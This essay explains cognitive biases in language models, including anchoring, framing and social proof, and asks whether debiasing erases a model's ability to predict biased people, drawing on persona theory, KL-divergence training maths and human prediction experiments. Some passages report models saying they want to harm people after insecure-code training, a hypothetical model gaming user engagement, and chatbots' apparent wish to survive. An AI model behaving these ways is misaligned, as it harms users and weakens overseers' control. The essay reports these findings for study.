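# Can language models be trained out of human cognitive biases and still predict biased people?

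## The difference between being biased and predicting bias

Large language models learn to produce text from an enormous body of human writing, so they tend to reproduce some of people's cognitive biases, which are regular errors in judgment. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tested 45 models, starts from this premise. The same writing also describes people's mistakes, in anecdotes, arguments and reports of experiments, and a model can use those descriptions to predict how people will go wrong. Developers would like to remove a model's biases without losing its ability to predict human ones, but it isn't obvious that they can, since the model learns both from the same text.

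### Framing, anchoring and social proof

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

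Saving 200 out of 600 is the same as losing 400, so the two questionnaires offer identical choices. Each student saw only one version, so no student contradicted himself. The inconsistency appears only between the groups, as a gap of 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) describes an experiment at the Exploratorium, a museum in San Francisco. Some visitors had to say whether the tallest redwood was more or less than 1,200 feet high, and others whether it was more or less than 180 feet. Everyone then guessed its height, and the mean guess was 844 feet after the high number and 282 feet after the low one. The redwood question comes from *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public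 goods* (Green, Jacowitz and colleagues, 1998), which found strong anchoring both in factual estimates and in the sums people said they would pay for public goods.

Social proof is taking something to be right because others endorse it, and conformity is giving up one's own answer for the group's. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated a college student among six to eight others and had each say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they unanimously named a wrong line. People doing this task alone err less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter never did. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, almost 11% did so ten or more times.

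Subjects gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities had roughly the same effect as three. A single truthful partner cut the errors to a quarter. When Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards, some said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right, which is social proof. Others had kept their own view but yielded to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, which is conformity without persuasion. The 36.8% error rate combines both kinds of error, as does a language model's percentage of wrong answers.

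### Two quantities

Susceptibility is how far a model's own answer moves when someone adds a biasing cue such as a frame, an anchor or a majority opinion. Researchers can measure it without human data by asking the model the same question with different cues and comparing its answers. For example, *CogBias* (2026), a set of bias tests for language models, includes a question about how common a disease is. The model sees it once after "Is it more or less than 80%?" and once after a low number.

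Human prediction is how well a model forecasts what real people answer or choose, including their errors. Measuring it requires human data, because the score is the distance between the forecast and what people did.

That distance can be measured for each person or for a whole population, and the two measures can disagree. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) warns that a model may raise its accuracy on individuals by always picking the biased option, and so misstate how people as a whole respond. Suppose that, in the disease problem, a model predicts the certain programme for every student who read about lives saved and the gamble for every student who read about deaths. It would predict 75% of the students correctly, but it would imply a framing effect of 100 percentage points, twice the real one. A model that guessed at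 random in the true proportions would reproduce the 50-point effect but predict only 63% of the students correctly. The population measure is better evidence of whether a model understands a bias.

### A worked example with the redwoods

Anchoring is convenient for keeping susceptibility and human prediction apart because it has a simple measure, the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after the high anchor − mean estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

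For the museum visitors this gives (844 − 282) ÷ (1,200 − 180) = 562 ÷ 1,020, or about 55%. The score would be 0% for people who ignored the anchor and 100% for people who repeated it. Kahneman calls 55% a typical value.

The anchoring index varies from question to question, though. Kahneman reports an index of just over 30% among museum visitors who were first asked about either $5 or $400, then said how much they would give each year to save seabirds from oil spills. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) replicated the redwood effect with 2,058 Americans, and found it again when the same people answered about three weeks later. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a standard way to choose anchors so that results from different questions could be pooled. They collected guesses from a group that saw no anchor, then set the low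 and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those guesses.

Now put the museum version to a language model in two ways. First ask for its own estimate after each anchor. Then, separately, ask what visitors would have guessed after each anchor. The true height of the tallest redwood is about 380 feet, a figure from *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022). Four invented models mark out the possibilities:

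| Model | Own estimates (after 1,200 / after 180) | Own index | Index it forecasts for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, right about people | 844 / 282 feet | 55% | 55% |
| Biased, wrong about people | 844 / 282 feet | 55% | 0% |
| Unbiased, wrong about people | 380 / 380 feet | 0% | 0% |
| Unbiased, right about people | 380 / 380 feet | 0% | 55% |

The bottom row is the target: an index near 0% for the model itself and a forecast of 55% for the visitors.

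People can be biased and not realize it. Kahneman describes estate agents who valued a house after seeing an asking price that the experimenters had set too high or too low. The agents had an anchoring index of 41%, but insisted that the asking price had not affected them. Business students had an index of 48% and admitted the influence.

A model in the top row might have separate knowledge about museum visitors, or it might give its own anchored answer to both questions and be right about people by coincidence. The table doesn't distinguish these cases, but debiasing (any intervention meant to lower susceptibility) would. A model with separate knowledge moves to the bottom row, while for a model without it, the bias it predicts in people shrinks along with its own, and it ends up in the row just above the bottom one.

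Something like that third row has happened in practice. Toubia and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer survey questions in the role of each of their participants. On the question about redwoods, the simulated people showed an anchoring effect, as the real ones had. But when asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the simulated people gave the correct answer, 54, and the anchor made no difference. That would be ideal if the model were answering for itself, but it failed as a forecast because the real participants did not all know the number and drifted towards the anchor. Another question described a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and protected against a flu that killed 10% of patients. About 45% of the real people refused it, compared with 4% of the simulated ones.

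The African question also points to a weakness in the redwood example. A model that has memorised 380 feet does not need to estimate, so its index of 0% on redwoods is little evidence of how it would handle a sales forecast or a medical prognosis. Kahneman's book also prints the 55%, so a model can recite that number without being able to predict anyone's answers. A fair test needs quantities the model does not already know and human results it has not read.

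### What the two stages of training teach

Developers build these systems in two stages. In the first, they gather text, largely from the internet, and train a network on what Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, describe as a next-token prediction task. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the result is a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token.

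This task does not favour true answers over false ones. The best prediction is about 844 if a passage reports what a museum visitor guessed after reading "1,200 feet", and 380 if the passage comes from a botany textbook. A good base model therefore needs both numbers, and it is not clear which, if either, should count as its own estimate.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. One part, instruction tuning, teaches the model to do what a user asks by training it on requests paired with suitable responses. In other parts, people or automatic graders score the model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For reasoning models, many of the tasks are math or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

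The two stages roughly match an old distinction in the study of decisions between normative accounts, which state how people should judge or choose, and descriptive accounts, which state how they do. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, note that the modern theory of risky choice began as a normative model of an idealised decision maker, not as a description of real people. Predicting human text is a descriptive task, but graders mostly reward answers that are correct or sensible, which is a normative standard. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) describes a possible drawback: if post-training narrows a model's responses towards those people approve of, the model may come to predict the behaviour people endorse instead of how they actually behave.

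### Why an adviser needs both

A patient who asks a model whether to have an operation should get the same advice whether the question mentions a 90% chance of surviving or a 10% chance of dying. But the doctor explaining the operation needs to know that the two phrasings will push patients in different directions. Similarly, an official drafting a referendum question needs to predict how each wording would shift the vote. A model that predicts voters will be unaffected by wording would serve the official badly.

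Kahneman gives the example of a $1 million cap on damages for personal injury. The cap would eliminate larger awards, but he expects it would also act as an anchor and raise many awards that would otherwise have been much smaller. An adviser that didn't understand anchoring would miss this second effect, while one that was itself anchored might recommend too high a cap. Someone who can predict anchoring can also use it against people, for example to sell them more. Shoppers in Iowa bought an average of seven cans of soup when a sign limited them to 12 each, twice as many as when there was no limit, and Kahneman attributes part of the difference to the anchor.

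### Biases worth keeping

An anchoring index of 0% does not always indicate good judgment, because some anchors are informative. Kahneman concedes that someone who knows next to nothing about Californian trees may reasonably treat 1,200 feet as a hint, since whoever wrote the question presumably knew the answer. But this doesn't fully explain anchoring in people, because plainly random numbers influence them about as much. Kahneman and Tversky had students spin a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, before estimating the percentage of UN members that are African. The mean estimates were 25% and 45%, respectively. (Kahneman gives the index as 44%, though these rounded means yield 36%.) German judges who rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter said they would give her eight months after a 9 and five months after a 3.

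Tests for bias in language models do not always separate useful information from noise. Lou and Sun asked models to predict Tesla's share price on the next Tuesday. One version of the question included the share's low on the previous Tuesday, and another included its high on that day. They treated a significant shift towards the added number as anchoring. Other questions in their set included a named player's prediction of the temperature. A careful forecaster would also move somewhat towards numbers like these. Majority opinion likewise deserves weight when the people who hold it have judged independently and know something about the matter. A model trained to give the same estimate whatever figure it had just read would also ignore the asking price of a house, which usually carries some information about the house.

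## Theories of the model as simulator or agent

A debiased model could fit either of the two unbiased rows of the redwood table, predicting people correctly or incorrectly. Which is more likely depends partly on what it means for a language model to have its own answer. On the simulator account, a model can produce the words of many characters and has no single set of dispositions, so an anchored answer belongs to whichever character is speaking. On the agent account, training gives the model stable dispositions and aims, so an anchored answer reflects the model's own dispositions.

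### Many authors in one network

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea behind the simulator account on an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three kinds of author. Some believed a set of statements A, some believed a different set B, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict the text, without labels showing who wrote each article.

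The network learned to write like the different types of author rather than like an average of them. Of the new articles it produced, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that the network could write as an author with beliefs about the encyclopedia's world, but that the network as a whole had no such beliefs.

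Real models show something similar, though less cleanly. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model continued it with Pat predicting that both would fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first, then explained why this was wrong. One example is weak evidence, but here the model both got the physics right and gave a plausible prediction of a naive person's mistake, and an adviser needs to do both.

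Andreas also discusses an experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are false. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. Attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and filling the prompt with conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so some of the false answers came from the character the model was simulating rather than from ignorance. Even when answering as the professor, the model got 42% wrong. With the standard prompt, large models did worse than small ones, as one would expect if they were better at predicting what people on the internet say.

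Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to chatbots, using the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object normally picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot can give answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model likewise maintains a distribution over characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one. They conclude that a chatbot built on a base model is "role-play all the way down", meaning that it has no character of its own beneath the roles it plays.

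Proponents of the simulator account often compare the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, but people attribute the failure to the student, not the laws. Similarly, the characters a model predicts do not become more rational as the model gets better at predicting them.

### The account as a mixture

In mathematical form, the simulator account makes the probability of an answer a weighted average:

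P(answer) = Σ w(c) × P(answer | c), summed over all characters c

Here w(c), the weight of character c, is the probability that c is speaking, and P(answer | c) is the probability that c would give this answer.

Suppose a model can produce only two characters, a typical person who gives the anchored answer 70% of the time and a careful reasoner who gives it 10% of the time. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the model gives the anchored answer 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 58% of the time. Post-training that moves the weights to 0.05 and 0.95 reduces this to 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13%. But the model can still produce the typical person, and a question about what a typical person would say puts all the weight on that character, so the model gives the anchored answer 70% of the time.

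Training could also reach 13% by changing the typical-person character while keeping the weights fixed. That character's anchored rate would have to fall to about 14%, which would also lower the model's forecast for typical people.

| Model | Weights (typical / careful) | Own answers anchored | Forecast for typical people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 / 0.2 | 58% | 70% |
| Training shifts the weights | 0.05 / 0.95 | 13% | 70% |
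| Training rewrites the typical person | 0.8 / 0.2 | 13% | 14% |

A test that measures only susceptibility to bias would give both trained models the same score, even though one of them can no longer predict people.

The weights can also change during a conversation, without training. Suppose the original model has just given an unanchored answer. The careful reasoner would do this 90% of the time and the typical person 30%, so the answer is evidence that the careful reasoner is speaking. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, lowers the typical person's weight from 0.8 to about 0.57 and raises the careful reasoner's from 0.2 to about 0.43. The chance that the next answer is anchored drops from 58% to 44%.

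One can write any set of probabilities as a mixture of characters, so the formula has little content by itself. It has real content only if a prompt can call up one character without the others, and if that character behaves the same way however much weight it has elsewhere. Andreas's network roughly met the first condition. Whether large models meet the second after post-training is an empirical question.

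### Post-training as the choice of a character

Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models. They warned that reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses scored answers, might break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defend a version of the simulator account for post-trained models. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's announcement of the theory describes human-like behaviour as the default, not something developers must work to instil. If so, an assistant's human biases need no special explanation.

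Some of their evidence comes from side effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests may start saying, in unrelated conversations, that they want to harm people. This does not happen when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would respond that way in each case. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious, but someone who writes them on request may just be following instructions.

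The same reasoning could apply to anchoring. Rewarding a model for estimating a redwood's height without being swayed by an anchor would favour a careful Assistant, who might still know well how other people err. But if the model were rewarded for saying that museum visitors ignore anchors, training would favour an Assistant who is wrong about people. The persona account therefore gives developers a reason to keep questions about the world separate from questions about human judgment when they write debiasing data.

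Studies of models' internals give the persona account some support. Researchers can break a network's activations into features, patterns that tend to stand for recognisable concepts. Most features work much the same way before and after post-training, and one study that Marks and colleagues cite found that fewer than 1% were new. They caution that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias this evidence towards the persona account.

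Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's traits can spread to other characters. They wrote a message in a user's voice, telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its task would be a probability problem about dice if a coin landed heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. They then had the model continue the message from the point where the user announces the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, the model systematically favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

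The Assistant's preferences don't affect a user's coin, so an accurate simulator would have kept the odds even. Marks and colleagues call one possible explanation persona leakage, in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. If an Assistant's resistance to anchors leaked in this way, the model would underestimate anchoring in everyone else. In the mixture formula, leakage changes the characters as well as their weights.

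### What reinforcement learning might add

The agent account explains the coin flips more directly. On this account, the model has acquired preferences, and they show whether or not the Assistant is speaking. There is also reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce such preferences, because the model produces whole answers and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, whether or not any human author worked that way. A base model, by contrast, learns from text that people have written, and its own output has no consequences during training.

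Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Networks that started with random weights and saw no human games learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so their skill cannot have come from imitating a character. It is less clear how much this happens in language models. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another study they cite, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities that the base model lacked.

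They also describe a middle position, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. For example, a company that rewarded user engagement might end up with a model that switches to whichever character the current user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if no single character had that goal.

Critics of the agent account reply that an agent behind the characters is an extra hypothesis, and that models rarely behave as if there were one. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual chat formatting, the model treated the request as part of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file, as a base model might have done. Shanahan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning does not make it any less problematic to take a chatbot's apparent wish to survive literally.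 Marks and colleagues say that the persona account did not seem to predict behaviour any worse during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training, though they did not measure this. They think that much more post-training could allow agency that belongs to no character.

On the agent account, a model trained out of a bias might still predict that bias in people, just as economists can avoid a bias in their own decisions and still forecast it in other people's. Training that rewarded accurate forecasts of people would tend to improve this skill, but the skill might decay if training never used it.

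### Covering all answers or concentrating on the best

Why might training rewrite the typical person when shifting the weights would be enough? One argument compares how the two stages of training measure error. Let p be a target distribution over answers and q the model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it has two directions:

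forward KL: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

reverse KL: D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the distributions match. Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it penalizes a model for giving little probability to answers that are common in the target, which makes it mass-covering. Reverse KL averages over the model's answers, so it penalizes a model for giving answers that are rare in the target, but only mildly for leaving answers out. It is called mode-seeking because a model can score fairly well by covering only one peak, or mode, of the target.

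Suppose 70% of people give an anchored answer and a model always gives it. The forward KL is infinite because the model assigns zero probability to the answers of the other 30%. The reverse KL is only log(1/0.7), or about 0.36.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that ordinary supervised training, which includes next-token prediction, minimises forward KL from the training text. A base model therefore has to cover the full range of human answers. In plain reinforcement learning, by contrast, if one answer has the highest reward, the best policy is to give that answer every time, even when the reward measures human preferences perfectly.

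To prevent such a collapse, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β × D(q‖base), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the ideal result is

q*(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also show that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising reverse KL from this ideal distribution.

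If the model that is anchored 58% of the time earns a reward of 1 for an unanchored answer and 0 for an anchored one, the ideal result depends on β, the weight of the penalty. It is anchored 34% of the time with β = 1, 16% with β = 0.5, and less than 0.01% with β = 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore make an answer extremely rare, though it never removes the answer completely.

In the mixture formula with β = 0.5, the reduction has two sources. The typical person's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.63, and that character's anchored rate on this question falls from 70% to 24%, because training also rewards the typical person's occasional unanchored answers. Even ideal training with a penalty therefore changes both the character's weight and its answers on the questions it grades. The model can still predict biased people only if the typical person's new behaviour does not carry over to questions about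 what people would say.

Real training can concentrate answers more than the ideal formula requires. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained models often settle on a few solutions even when others earn nearly the same reward. *SAGE* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the formula multiplying by the base model's probabilities, which favours answers that were already common. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training early. Forward KL would avoid the narrowing, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that it requires samples from the ideal distribution, which are impractical to obtain. The paper proposes an approximation instead.

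Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, use the difference between forward and reverse KL divergence to explain why instruction tuning made models worse at predicting divided populations. This cannot be the whole explanation, because both divergences have the same minimum. The choice between them matters only when a model cannot match its target distribution exactly or stops training before it does. The reward may also narrow the target itself. Supervised post-training can have a similar effect, since a model trained on answers that are all free of anchoring bias can match them fully without covering the range of answers people give.

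### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Reinforcement learning, which is mode-seeking, tends to erase less of a model's earlier knowledge than supervised fine-tuning, which is mass-covering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why, although one might expect the opposite. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on language models and robotic models that had reached similar performance on a new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Models forgot more the further they moved from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence on the new task, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to that point.

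*Retaining by Doing* (2025) illustrates the effect with a simulated model that has one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. Forward KL pulled probability away from the old peak to cover the new target, and the overlap with the old distribution fell by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the new peak into place and left the old one largely intact. Based on experiments with language models, the paper attributes the benefit to training on the model's own recent answers. Supervised training on such answers also reduced forgetting.

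These findings are compatible with the narrowing of answers, because they concern different prompts. Reinforcement learning could make an assistant's own estimates nearly identical while barely changing what the model writes when asked to continue a museum visitor's sentence. That would be encouraging for debiasing. But a forecast for a whole population needs the spread of human answers, and a model could keep its old skill at continuing people's text without keeping that spread.

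### What to look for in experiments

If the simulator account is right, naming a different character in the prompt should considerably change a model's susceptibility to bias. A debiased model should still give anchored answers when asked to speak as an ordinary person, and shifting its internal activations towards another character should change its biases too. On the agent account, susceptibility should stay fairly constant across roles, and the model's traits should appear even in text it writes for other people. How accurately it predicts people should depend on whether training rewarded those predictions.

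Researchers can ask a model to answer as a museum visitor, or ask the Assistant to estimate what percentage of visitors will give an anchored answer. Training might impair one ability but not the other, so an experiment that uses only one method cannot show that the model has lost its knowledge of the bias.

No one can predict from theory alone what a given training run will do, because different internal changes can produce the same graded answers. Marks and colleagues give an example with two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could earn full marks either by learning to play an Alice who lies or by switching to Bob, who honestly doesn't know.

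Debiasing poses the same problem. Suppose training grades only the model's own estimates of redwoods. The penalty for drifting from the base model is also computed only on those prompts, so it does not directly prevent changes in the model's forecasts of museum visitors' answers, which depend on the same network. Whether those forecasts change depends on how learning carries over from one kind of prompt to the other, which neither the mixture formula nor the KL divergences determine.

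## Whether people must share a bias to predict it

Theory alone does not settle whether a debiased model can still predict biased people, but there is some experimental evidence about humans. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed since the 1980s about how people predict each other, including whether having a bias yourself lets you foresee it in someone else.

### Simulation and theory

On the simulation account, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman put forward, people use their own minds as models of other minds. To predict what a colleague will do, you feed your own decision-making the beliefs and desires you think the colleague has and see what it decides, but you treat the result as a prediction and don't act on it. *The triumph of a reasonable man*, an essay on the philosopher Stephen Stich, compares this to engineers testing a scale model in a wind tunnel. (The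 simulator account of language models is a different idea, about the characters a model can write.)

According to the theory account, often called theory-theory, people predict behavior by applying stored information about how people behave, much as they use a rough folk physics to predict where a ball will land. They may be unable to put this information into words. Stich and Shaun Nichols defended this account, first in *Folk Psychology* and later with experiments.

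In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (1996), Nichols, Stich and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just met Maria, an Italian. You could predict that Sven will think Maria likes pasta by pretending to hold his beliefs and drawing the conclusion yourself, or by applying what you know about how people reason. Both methods give the right answer, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of which one you used.

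Wrong predictions are more informative than correct ones about how people predict each other. If nearly everyone has a bias but hardly anyone has heard of it, people who rely on stored information should fail to predict it. People who simulate the other person's decision should predict it correctly, because their own decision-making contains the same bias. According to Nichols and colleagues, simulation can go wrong only if the predictor's decision-making differs from the other person's or the predictor starts from the wrong beliefs and desires. If experimenters rule out both and people still predict wrongly, they were probably not simulating.

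### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer reported a suitable bias in 1975. She sold $1 tickets for a football pool at an insurance agency a few days before the Super Bowl. Some people chose their ticket, and others were given one. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had not.

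When Stich and Nichols described this experiment to undergraduates, the students predicted no significant difference between the two groups. Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris objected that the students had little chance to simulate Langer's subjects. Langer's subjects each knew of only one condition and had owned a ticket for days, while the students heard about both conditions and answered within a minute or two. Stich and Nichols conceded the point.

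Nichols and colleagues then designed a version without the delay. They gave 30 people a ticket each for a $30 lottery, letting half of them pick from three tickets, and had them all spend about five minutes judging whether sentences were grammatical. People who hadn't picked their ticket wanted $1.60 on average to sell it back, while those who had wanted $6.29.

The researchers then made two films of an accomplice going through the same procedure, identical except for the first two minutes, in which he either received a ticket or chose one. They showed one film to 39 people and the other to 38, and asked them to predict his price. The predictions averaged $9.37 without a choice and $7.82 with one, the reverse of the actual effect. Some predictions were absurdly high, and excluding those above $15 changed the averages to $3.47 without a choice and $4.62 with one. Neither difference was statistically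 significant. The same viewers also predicted his judgments of the sentences, and were right 84% of the time.

Nichols and colleagues argue that this rules out both excuses. The viewers came from the same population as the ticket holders, so they presumably made decisions in the same way, and they had watched everything that happened. The simple explanation on the theory account is that folk psychology contains no information about this effect.

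Without the extreme predictions, there was still a gap of $1.15 in the right direction, about a quarter of the real gap of $4.69. With fewer than 40 viewers per film and such varied guesses, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. It is good evidence that viewers did not foresee the full effect, but they may have foreseen part of it.

### The dispute over the effect

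Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber tried to reproduce the ticket effect and failed. They suggested that researchers might have published the two successes and left many failures unreported. They thought the effect probably existed but might depend on details such as how much the seller interacts with the experimenter and what the seller does while waiting. If so, it is hard to be sure that the film showed the details that would have produced the effect in its viewers. They also suggested that seeing the man on film might have led viewers to study his behaviour instead of imagining themselves in his place.

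Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) answered each point in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, a reply published before the chapter it defends. The film showed every detail that Kühberger and colleagues had listed, and the viewers were a random sample from the same pool as the ticket holders. People can usually see the person whose behaviour they are predicting, so if seeing the person stops them from simulating, simulation cannot explain much everyday prediction. They also argued that it didn't matter whether the effect was easy to reproduce, because the ticket holders in this experiment had shown it, and viewers who were simulating them should have predicted it, whatever its cause.

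That last argument works only if something in the procedure caused the effect. With 15 people in each group, a few unusually high prices could have produced the difference by chance, and viewers could not have foreseen that through simulation. If the difference was due to chance, viewers who expected none were right about people in general.

Nichols and colleagues also cited experiments in which people felt more in control of a chance event, such as drawing a marble from a can, when they had a choice. But feeling in control is different from asking a higher price for a ticket. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may be reluctant to sell a ticket they chose even if they don't think it is more likely to win. They also note that earlier researchers had questioned whether some findings of this kind replicate.

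Stich and Nichols later gave up part of their argument, the claim that a prediction cannot come from simulation if it depends on what someone knows about psychology. After criticism from the philosopher Jane Heal, they accepted that knowledge can affect simulation too, as they explain in *Rethinking Co-cognition* (1998). In *Cognitive penetrability, rationality and restricted simulation* (1997), they also argue that "simulation" covers too many different processes for it to be useful to ask which side is right.

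One way to defend simulation is to limit it to reasonable steps of thought, like Sven's conclusion about Maria. People's failure to predict irrational behaviour is then no evidence against simulation, but they must predict biases in some other way. Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, renewed the argument from error with a wider range of mistakes by children and adults. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* replies that simulation can explain even systematic mistakes, including those of people who expect others to be too rational or too irrational. Many researchers now accept that people use both methods.

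### Buyers who misjudge owners

The endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it, is much easier to reproduce than Langer's effect. *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, 2000) used it to test how well people predict a bias when they are not in the situation that triggers it. The researchers gave Cornell University mugs to 31 students and asked each for the lowest price they would accept to sell theirs. Another 30 students, who had no mugs, gave the most they would pay for one. Each group then estimated the other's average price.

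| | Owners' price | Buyers' price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual averages | $5.40 | $1.56 | $3.84 |
| With owners' estimate of buyers | $5.40 | $2.93 | $2.47 |
| With buyers' estimate of owners | $4.06 | $1.56 | $2.50 |

Both groups predicted the direction of the effect and about two-thirds of its size. In a second study, 43 students predicted a little over half of its size. Offering $2 for an estimate within 50 cents of the truth made no significant difference. Asking for the estimate before the student's own price also made no significant difference, so students were probably not just anchoring on a number they had written down.

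These errors can be expensive. In a third study, students acting as buyers' agents received $10 to buy a mug from an owner and could keep any change, but they could make only one offer. On average, they offered $4.92 while owners wanted $6.83, and only 19% of the offers succeeded. The agents earned an average of 75 cents, but they would have averaged $2.15 if they had offered $6.50 every time. In a later version, agents and owners who failed to reach a deal rated the other person's greed as a more likely reason than the endowment effect.

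People also mispredict the endowment effect in themselves. Nichols and colleagues describe an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, who asked students to imagine owning a mug and predict the price they would sell it for. One group predicted $3.73 on average, but wanted $5.40 once they had the mug. Nichols and colleagues treat this as evidence against simulation, because the predictor and the person predicted made decisions in the same way, and imagining that you own a mug should be easy.

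The last study by Van Boven and colleagues suggests that imagining ownership may not be so easy. All 54 participants acted as buyers' agents, but 29 of them first received a mug to keep. These mug owners offered an average of $6.24 for someone else's mug, while the other participants offered $5.36. Mug owners also gave a higher price when asked what they would have wanted as sellers ($5.91 against $5.06). This fits a version of simulation in which people cannot fully imagine a feeling they do not currently have. The evidence is mixed, though, because mug owners' direct predictions of an owner's price were only $0.45 higher ($5.35 against $4.90), which could be chance. People who relied instead on a stored rule that others value things about as much as they do might also have offered more after receiving a mug.

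Teaching people about the bias may not replace experiencing it. In the first mug study, 28 of the students had learned about the endowment effect in a psychology course, where the lecture described an almost identical mug experiment. Their estimates were off by an average of $1.54, compared with $1.17 for those who had not been taught about it, but the difference was not significant. Van Boven and colleagues warn against making much of this, since they did not test what the students remembered. They also did not report whether the course had reduced the students' own endowment effect, so the comparison cannot show how being free of the bias affects prediction. *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2001) also describes how hard it is for people to learn about the psychology of ownership.

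### The curse of knowledge

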